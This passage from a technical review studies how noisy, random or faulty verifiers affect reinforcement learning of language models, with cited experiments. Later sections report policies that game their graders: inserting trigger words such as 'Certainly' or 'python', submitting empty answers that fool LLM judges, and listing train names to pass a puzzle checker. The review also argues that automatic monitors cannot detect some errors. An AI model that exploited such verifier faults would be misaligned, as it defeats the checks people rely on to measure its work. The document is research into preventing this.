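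| | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 12,769 with a wrong answer from the model | 2,048 that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Recheck of the wrong labels | Yes | None reported |
| Passes through the data | 3 | About 15 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| KL penalty | None | Small |

The choice of problems probably matters most. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved sometimes but not always. The model therefore had a real chance of answering mislabeled problems correctly, and training on correctly labeled ones could make those correct answers more likely. Zhu and Kang did not filter their problems this way, so their data may include many for which the model nearly always gave the wrong answer listed in the key.

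Some of the labels that Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong may have been right. They counted an answer as wrong if their verifier rejected it, and correct answers in an unexpected form are likely to be found among the most frequent rejected answers. If 16.4% of these labels were correct, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, a nominal 70% of wrong labels would really be about 59%.

Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate five times as high as Rahman and colleagues did, nearly a fifth more steps, and no KL penalty. Their policy could therefore move much further from its starting point, which should have given active labels more influence. But Rahman and colleagues showed their models each wrong label about 15 times, which should have strengthened the effect of active labels in their runs.

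Results still conflict at moderate noise, where 20% to 30% of labels are wrong. Zhu and Kang report measurable losses, while Rahman and colleagues see little difference from clean training. Neither group reports a run with the other's settings, so it is unclear which differences in the settings matter. A developer with a strong model and problems of middling difficulty has some reason to expect the milder outcome, but neither study establishes a percentage of wrong labels that would be safe for another model.

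Both studies also found that Qwen models can improve when nearly all the labels are wrong. Those gains cannot come from learning which answers are correct. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, rewarding only the answer format did at least as well, so a benchmark score can rise a long way without an answer key.

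## Why random or wrong rewards sometimes raised scores

If a coin toss decides each reward, J is zero, and in theory training should not move a policy in any consistent direction. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In any experiment on noisy rewards, a policy that improves under a faulty verifier might therefore have improved just as much with random rewards.

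### Five rewards and ten models

Before GRPO training, the model scored 49.4%. Shao and colleagues trained it for 300 steps on competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward rule between runs.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the reference | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
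| Incorrect label | its answer matches that most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss favors it | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | +13.8 |

Whether the format reward or the random reward ranks higher depends on when training stops. At step 150, the policy trained on the format reward scored 71.4% and the one trained on random rewards scored 65.0%. The size of the random reward's effect hardly depended on how often the policy received it. With a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one of the 1,024 rollouts in each step received a reward.

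The gains did not carry over to most other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed about the same or got worse with random, incorrect and format rewards.

The gains from incorrect labels are easier to explain than those from random rewards. A rollout can match a wrong label only if it states a readable final answer, so the model also learns the format. Some wrong answers follow mostly sound reasoning, which the reward can reinforce. Zhu and Kang also later found that some of these labels were correct.

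Random rewards don't favor any kind of answer, even when most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so it penalizes answers with below-average rewards, and most of those are correct too.

### A habit of writing code

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote out the output it predicted. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to 95.6%.

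Shao and colleagues tested whether the habit of writing Python causes the gains. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When the researchers rewarded only answers that contained no Python, rewarding good formatting stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding answers that matched incorrect labels still produced the full gain on MATH-500.

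Greater use of code explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracies, the rise in the share of answers using code from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, less than half of the gain. Shao and colleagues found another useful habit, avoiding repetition. Rewarding it also improved the Qwen math models but did little for the others.

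### How clipping could turn noise into a direction

A random reward has no reason to favor code, so something else has to push the policy toward it. Shao and colleagues point to ratio clipping, the limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. In their set-up, the algorithm makes eight updates from each batch of rollouts, so probabilities have time to drift before the policy writes new ones. The mechanism works as follows:

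1. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. The ratio starts at 1.
2. Random rewards push the token up in some rollouts and down in others. While the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, these pushes cancel on average.
3. If the ratio rises above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push from rollouts with a positive advantage. The downward push from the others remains, so the average push is downward.
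4. If the ratio falls below 0.8, clipping removes the downward push, and the average push is upward.

The effect of clipping described so far only returns tokens to their starting probabilities. Clipping also favors likely tokens, because no probability can exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, and it can never reach the upper one. Clipping therefore corrects a large fall but never a rise, so over many batches the token tends to become more likely. The same is true of every token with a probability above about 0.83. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping corrects it in both directions.

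The policy would then do more of whatever it already does most. That helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because its usual style is also its more accurate one. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but those answers were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for answers in plain language. Reinforcing its usual style therefore brings no benefit.

To test whether clipping caused the gains, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. They switched it off in the code in some runs, and in others they changed one of two batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts produced a single update. On average, scores improved reliably with clipping but not with any of the three changes. However, the single-update runs made only an eighth as many updates, so they may just have been learning more slowly. With clipping switched off directly, results varied widely between runs, and some reached high accuracy.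 Shao and colleagues first called the clipping explanation a conjecture, but the abstract of their 2026 revision presents it as established.

### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse.

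The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages zero, so much of it cancels over many rollouts, while a small push that always points the same way accumulates.

The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence, but chance could have produced some of them. Suppose a habit appears in 65% of answers and changes only through the random drift expected when J is zero. The habit would end up in every answer in about 65% of runs and in no answers in about 35%, so its average frequency across runs would stay the same. A few successful runs could therefore come from either chance or a real push toward the habit, and distinguishing the two requires averaging over many runs.

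*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports large gains without clipping when the reward depends on an answer's format and length. This shows that a policy can improve without clipping or an answer key. But the result has a similar limit as evidence, because such a reward favors some answers over others and so gives training a direction even without clipping.

Chen and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, which is lower when the policy is more confident, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. When they trained the same model on harder AIME problems, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated and improved little. Greater confidence alone therefore does not explain the gains.

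### Do stronger models benefit more?

Instead of clipping, Chen and colleagues emphasize how strong the model already is. They calculate how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when rewards are random. For a group of G rollouts, of which n are correct, the expected loss and its variance are:

expected loss = n(G − n) / G

variance = n(G − n) / (4G)

With 8 correct answers out of 16, the expected loss is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, the expected loss is 1.75 and the variance is about 0.44. A policy that is usually right should therefore train more steadily, which matches the smoother curves that Chen and colleagues observed for stronger models.

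But the formula does not explain why accuracy rises. Under a perfect verifier, the total advantage of the correct answers, before division by the standard deviation, is also n(G − n)/G, so the expected loss cancels it completely. On average, random rewards push correct answers neither up nor down, whatever the model's strength.

The experiments also cover a narrower range of models than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues report gains for QwQ-32B and for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They present these gains as evidence from outside the Qwen math models, but QwQ also comes from the Qwen team. The Llama version's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients became too large. The paper is inconsistent about whether this model had already seen MATH-500. Its main text describes the original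 Llama and the teacher model as contaminated, while an appendix calls the Llama family uncontaminated.

Other groups have not always found gains, even with Qwen. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Those experiments used a learning rate one fifth as high, smaller batches and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, so they are not conclusive.

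### Recalling the test

Qwen models may have been trained on MATH-500 problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the models, Qwen reproduced none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

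This is strong evidence that the test problems were in Qwen's training data, but it does not prove that random rewards work by helping the model recall them. Shao and colleagues note that the model stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, where a memorized answer would be wrong. But it stops writing code when a problem is reworded, so familiarity affects how it reasons.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model on arithmetic expressions that a program had just generated. Correct rewards produced steady gains, and the model eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable improvement. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

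The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the model almost never got the long decimal answers exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers, but the random reward was still either 1 or 0. The two rewards therefore differed in more than their accuracy. Second, long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics. Random rewards may have failed because the model had no useful habit to strengthen, whether or not it had seen the problems.

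AIME 2025 is a closer match because it contains ordinary competition problems written after the models' training data ended. Random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, the changes from all the rewards other than correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each test has only 30 problems, but the smaller gains are what one would expect if familiar problems account for much of the effect.

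Recall and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthens the tokens of memorized answers, because the model already gives them high probabilities. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that specific layers in the model cause a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a problem the model had learned to solve.

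### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may have come from how researchers measured the untrained model. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, a fixed conversation layout that these models had not learned. Training on almost any reward gives the model practice with the template. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already learned the template, gained little.

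Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued more broadly that a trained model should beat what simple prompting achieves without training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the dispute, gives the critics' figure for the untrained model as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With that baseline, random rewards would have added 6.5 percentage points instead of 21.4.

Results from Shao and colleagues support the criticism. They tried five prompts on the untrained model, and its accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%, with the highest score coming from a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, only 2 points above that score, while the one trained on correct rewards reached 78.5%. Picking the best of five prompts somewhat overstates the untrained model's accuracy, but changing the prompt still produced most of the gain seen with random rewards.

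### Gains on problems that no model had seen

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B on newly generated word problems, so neither recall nor a special Qwen habit can explain their results. They started from two saved versions of the model. One came from the end of general pre-training, which used mostly web text. The other came from shortly after the developers had switched to a selected mixture with more task-focused data.

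To hold everything but the model constant, the researchers generated rollouts in advance, assigned random rewards once, and trained both versions on identical copies.

| Rollouts written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
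| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same rollouts and rewards. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many rollouts in a group are correct and cannot account for that difference. What the model learned before reinforcement learning must also matter.

However, the best runs scored far above the average. One run reached 80.0%, while the average gain in its row was 4.5 points, so most runs in that row improved little or got worse. Picking the best run also requires an accurate answer key.

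In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. With no real questions, the policy can only have learned something general, such as how to lay out its reasoning or state a final answer. This suggests that random rewards work by making an existing skill easier to use, at least in this model.

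### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens existing habits | Code use and accuracy rise together in Qwen math models but not in Llama | Chen and colleagues often saw gains without clipping |
| The model recalls test problems | Large gains on MATH-500 and small ones on AIME 2025 | Mao and colleagues saw gains on new problems |
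| Stronger models lose less to random rewards | Stronger models train more steadily | The formula predicts no average gain |
| The starting score was too low | Prompts alone recover most of the gain | Why random updates would teach the format |

Several of these explanations may be true of the same model. An experiment to separate them would train one model with and without clipping for the same number of updates, and repeat each condition with many random seeds. It would test each trained model on MATH-500 and on new problems of the same style and difficulty, and compare its scores with those of the original model using the best available prompt.

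If clipping is the cause, the average gain should disappear without it on both sets of problems. If recall is the cause, the gain should appear only on the old problems. If the successes are luck, scores should rise in some runs without clipping and fall in others, with an average change close to zero. The existing studies each cover part of this design, but their results are hard to combine because they use different prompts, batch sizes and test problems.

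### Controls for experiments on noisy rewards

Developers can guard against being misled by these gains without knowing what causes them. *Spurious Rewards*, as presented at ICML 2026, recommends including runs with spurious rewards as a control. A random-reward run shows how much a policy gains when the verifier provides no information, and a format-reward run shows how much comes from putting answers in the expected format.

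Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so correct verdicts added only 7.7 points. If a noisy verifier raised the score by 26 points, it would preserve 4.6 of those 7.7 points, or about 60%. Without the random-reward baseline, it would seem to preserve 89% of the benefit (26 of 29.1 points). Random-reward runs vary so much that the comparison needs several of them.

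Experiments also need more than one family of models, and test problems written after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods, training on a single example and rewarding the model's most common answer. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on other families.

The same problem may affect much of the research on faulty rewards, since most of it relies on Qwen models. Some studies also tested other model families, and not every Qwen model has the habits of the math versions. But when a study without a random-reward control reports that Qwen tolerates a high rate of wrong rewards on MATH-500, the result may be due more to the model than to the verifier.

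## Errors the model learns to trigger

Unlike random rewards, a systematic false positive favors every response that contains its trigger. The trigger can spread until every response earns a reward, as in the earlier example of a judge that accepts a particular opening phrase.

### How a trigger spreads

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also any response that contains a certain word. The policy initially solves 20% of problems and happens to use the word in 5% of its responses. Responses with the word always earn a reward, while the rest earn one only 20% of the time. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that contain the word) from its initial 5%.

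In this example J starts at 0.95 and never drops below zero, because the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If the errors were random, a positive J would mean accuracy tends to rise. But a policy can also increase its reward by replacing honest attempts, which the verifier often rejects, with trigger responses that it always accepts. If most trigger responses are wrong, accuracy can fall while J is still positive.

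Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors gain ground on correct answers. They assume a verifier with no false negatives and very small training steps. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the changes to the model's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Then q grows if:

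(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term creates the feedback loop because it is never negative and grows with q. The first term measures whether learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. In the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable score for each of the three groups, the first term is −1 and the squared length is 2. The condition then becomes q > 1/2, so whichever kind of accepted response is more common takes over. In a language model the groups share parameters, so the threshold can be higher or lower than 1/2.

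Moya and colleagues ran a simulation with a simple policy. Accuracy rose throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%. They also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. They had made this outcome likely by first training the model on examples that included copied hints.

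### Planted faults and four outcomes

In the arithmetic task that Egashira and colleagues used to study planted faults, a model adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 questions per step. No question appeared twice, so the models could not memorize answers. The researchers sorted the results into four outcomes:

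- **Ideal:** the verifier makes almost no errors, and accuracy rises as far as the model and task allow.
- **Delay:** accuracy rises more slowly but ends close to the ideal level.
- **Plateau:** accuracy improves and then levels off well below the ideal.
- **Collapse:** accuracy falls during training, sometimes to almost nothing.

The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

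| Fault in the verifier | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
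| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The plateaus and collapses appeared again with three random seeds and with the larger OLMo3-32B. The boundary between delay and plateau is less clear, because OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers, which is a large loss if the error only delays learning.

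Qwen could still solve most of the problems when training plateaued. With 16 attempts per question, the policy trained on the "Certainly" fault solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% after clean training. It was much less reliable on a single attempt because correct answers no longer earned higher rewards than wrong ones.

### Why one word did more damage than another

The policy behaved differently with each trigger word. With "Certainly", it opened its response with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote imitation Python code and made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. Rewarding the word "python" therefore also rewarded a method that gave wrong answers.

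To predict the effect of a trigger, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They sample responses from the untrained model, score them with the reliable verifier and calculate each response's advantage in its group. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is:

C(t) = average advantage of the responses that contain t

The value is positive when responses with the trigger are correct more often than the others in their groups, and negative when they are correct less often.

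The researchers tested this measure on three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. They trained a separate policy for each of 51 phrases, of which 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 a negative one. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
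| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct reasoning. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer phrase disappeared and the more common one took over. The policy with the more common phrase ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

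Gupta and Joshi summarize these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit a simple product. "Let me verify" did less damage than "add the first", although its conditional advantage was negative and its frequency was about the same.

The pattern would be better explained by how quickly the model learns the trigger compared with how quickly it learns to solve the problems honestly. A response with a trigger that always works earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns the policy's current accuracy on average. The trigger therefore adds 0.8 to the expected reward when accuracy is 20%, but only 0.1 when it is 90%. As accuracy rises, a rare, harmful trigger may lose most of its advantage before it has spread.

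Runs in which the trigger worked less reliably support this explanation. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the verifier accepted them 50% of the time, the policy never exploited the fault and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

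Models do not learn to trigger every error. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models had no effect on it. When the trigger was a response length within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The damage was greater for lengths around 300 tokens, close to the length the policy would have settled on anyway.

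### A smaller tolerance that did more harm

Verifiers often allow for rounding by accepting numbers close to the reference. If the right answer is 80, a two-sided tolerance of 10% accepts anything from 72 to 88, while a one-sided tolerance might accept only 80 to 88. The one-sided verifier makes fewer errors at the start of training because it accepts only some of the wrong answers that the two-sided verifier accepts. But in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one-sided tolerances led to lower accuracy than two-sided ones, especially for OLMo.

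The policy probably learns to overestimate because a one-sided tolerance puts the right answer at the edge of the accepted range, where a slight underestimate gets no reward. If the right answer is 80, aiming for 84 is safer than aiming for 80. With a two-sided tolerance, the right answer is in the middle of the range, so a policy that makes small mistakes still does best by aiming for it.

The false-positive rate came close to 100% under both kinds of tolerance, so neither the rate at the start of training nor the rate at the end predicted which verifier would do more harm.

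### Working around false negatives

A systematic false negative also changes what the policy writes, but the policy usually still has to be correct to earn a reward. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, both models stopped using the mark and ended within half a point of clean training. OLMo lost far more when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, because it could not avoid those errors by changing its format.

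In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but accuracy eventually rose in both models. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English, with repeated words that made the language detector misclassify the text.

The policy can't avoid every false negative by changing how it writes. If the verifier rejects all answers in one subject, the policy gets no useful signal there. Even avoidable false negatives can do lasting harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers that lacked the formatting mark, OLMo finished 8.9 points lower than it did with clean training.

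Two faults can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" trigger, and gave no reward when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the trigger, so the faults only delayed its training. OLMo collapsed under the same faults.

### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

Longer training does not fix a plateau, because the faulty verifier has stopped distinguishing between responses. Egashira and colleagues therefore replaced it with the perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but to prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use it on every second step.

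The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response and produced no updates, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. Mixing in these steps works for a plateau because the faulty verifier is harmless once it accepts everything. In a collapse, the faulty verifier pushes the policy toward wrong answers until that point, and one step in ten with the perfect verifier is too few to reverse the damage.

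Moya and colleagues used correct verdicts in a more targeted way. They checked a sample of accepted responses, then added a correction to each update to make the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. On the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

### Mathematical verifiers that failed in training

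*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based verifiers with language-model verifiers. The rules erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, so the researchers built combined verifiers, in which a language model rechecked only the answers the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the oracle reward.

In the table, precision is the share of the model's acceptances that were right, and recall is the share of correct answers that it accepted. Both cover only answers that the rules had rejected.

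| Model added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Best average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| General 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |
| general-verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5B model a more accurate verifier but a worse source of rewards. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply while the oracle reward fell. The policy had begun to submit single characters or long stretches of meaningless text. On a science dataset, the policy trained with this verifier scored 35.9%, below the untrained model's 36.4%, while a policy trained with the rules alone scored 41.4%.

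The best-score column hides part of the damage, since it shows the fine-tuned verifier slightly ahead of the rules.

Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers on wrong answers designed to mislead them. The general 1.5B model accepted many of these, but no policy exploited it in training. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find such answers. Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning accepted almost none of the misleading answers. In a training run with one of these verifiers, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward.

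The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model also saw the original question, while the general model saw only the reference and the submitted answer. That difference may matter, since *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) found that judges were much harder to fool when their instructions left out the question.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the reference answer for each question. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the judge kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the responses had become the same short opening phrase.

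The researchers then gave several judges responses that contained no solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These rates are weak evidence of how the judges treat ordinary wrong answers, which do contain an answer. The danger is that during training, a policy can switch from ordinary wrong answers to responses like these.

### Logic puzzles with a missing rule

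Models can also exploit exact rules that check the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model sees several trains and must find a rule that explains why some go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The basic verifier checks only whether the submitted rule gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

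Renaming the trains and checking the same response again revealed this, because a real rule still works after the change and a list of names does not. On 250 of the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano submitted such a list 184 times. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini submitted none at its lowest reasoning effort and more than 80 at its highest.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR, but their survey of models is weak evidence for this. They had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR gave no lists. GPT-5 nano alone produced about three quarters of the lists they found.

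The training experiment is more convincing. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model whose training differed only in the verifier. With the basic verifier, the reward began to diverge from the stricter verifier's score around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. When the stricter verifier supplied the rewards, the gap stayed near zero. The basic verifier caused performance on the real task to level off but not fall, which is a plateau in the terms used for the arithmetic task.

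In all these cases, the researchers needed information from outside the training loop to confirm the failure. Moya and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. If two accounts of which accepted answers are correct both fit the verifier's verdicts, training produces the same records under either one, so no automatic monitor can use those records to tell which account is true. A person who reads the responses adds outside knowledge and can easily spot an empty answer, but will find it much harder to spot code that fails on one untested input.

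### Leaky tests that did little harm

Wrong programs that pass weak tests are also systematic false positives, but they do not always spread during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks. One earned rewards for passing the original tests, which number about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criteria for judging it, and trained each version with five seeds.

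After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set, and this share barely changed. Just under half of those programs were actually wrong, and most of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set or in how it ran.

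Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps, and the share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive didn't grow in them either. In one of the two, however, a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

The small difference on new tasks is only weak evidence that bad rewards do little harm. Even with the better tests, training improved accuracy on new tasks by only about two points, so there was little gain to lose. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain.

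Still, the false positives had 400 steps to spread and did not. Several features of the task may explain this:

- **No shared trigger.** A wrong program passes the tests for one task and is useless on the next. "Certainly", by contrast, worked on every question, as did listing the trains. This fits the multiplication experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, where a wrong answer spread much more when many questions accepted it.
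- **No easy shortcut.** A program that passes three tests usually does most of what the task requires, so writing a wrong one that passes is about as hard as writing a correct one. An empty answer that fools a judge takes no skill at all.
- **Competition from correct programs.** In about 88% of the groups with at least one accepted program, at least one of the accepted programs passed the larger set of tests. Correct and incorrect programs in such a group got the same advantage, so the update had no reason to favor the incorrect ones.

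Zhang also found that the untrained models already made the same mistakes. In 9 of the 11 most persistent cases, the untrained models' accepted wrong programs produced the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. However, errors that exist before training can still become harmful, since the arithmetic models also used their trigger phrases before training. The lack of a shared shortcut is a more likely reason that the errors in Zhang's study were harmless, but no experiment has varied that factor alone in a language model.

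### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. They claim that the structure determines whether training is delayed, levels off or collapses, and that the rate determines how severe that outcome is.

The arithmetic experiments strongly support the general claim. Accepting a random half of wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting responses with the word "python" lowered it by 85 points, despite a much lower initial error rate. The one-sided tolerance also did more harm than the two-sided one, although it started with fewer errors. The results of Huang and colleagues also support the claim, since the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on a fixed set of answers but failed in training.

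How often a trigger works can determine whether training collapses, as well as how much it slows. When Egashira and colleagues varied only how often the "python" trigger worked, training collapsed at 100%, was severely delayed at 80%, and was almost ideal at 50%. Random errors can also do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random flips lowered scores by up to 30.7 points, a larger drop than the "Certainly" trigger caused in Qwen.

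The effect of reward errors depends on the policy as well as on the errors' structure and rate. The same fault ruined one Qwen model and had no effect on another that never used the word that triggered it. Chance also matters. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed, though only their random seeds differed.

The survey's thesis is also hard to test because of how it defines its central term, "exploitable". A false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and a developer may learn this only after the damage has begun. A developer can use conditional advantage and initial frequency to predict before training whether a false positive is exploitable, but calculating them requires already suspecting a particular trigger and having a reliable verifier to score the responses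 that contain it.

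## Graders that score steps or rubrics

Many tasks have no reliable check of the final answer. For example, a medical question rarely has a single correct response. On hard mathematics, an answer check often rejects every rollout in a group, which leaves the policy with no training signal. In these cases developers use more detailed graders. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and a rubric judge is a language model that checks a response against a list of criteria (the rubric).

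Step graders and rubric graders can both fail in two ways. The grader may misapply its standard, for example by crediting a warning that the response never gives. Or the standard itself may be wrong, for example if it rewards every relevant fact but doesn't penalize invented ones. Using a more accurate grader reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

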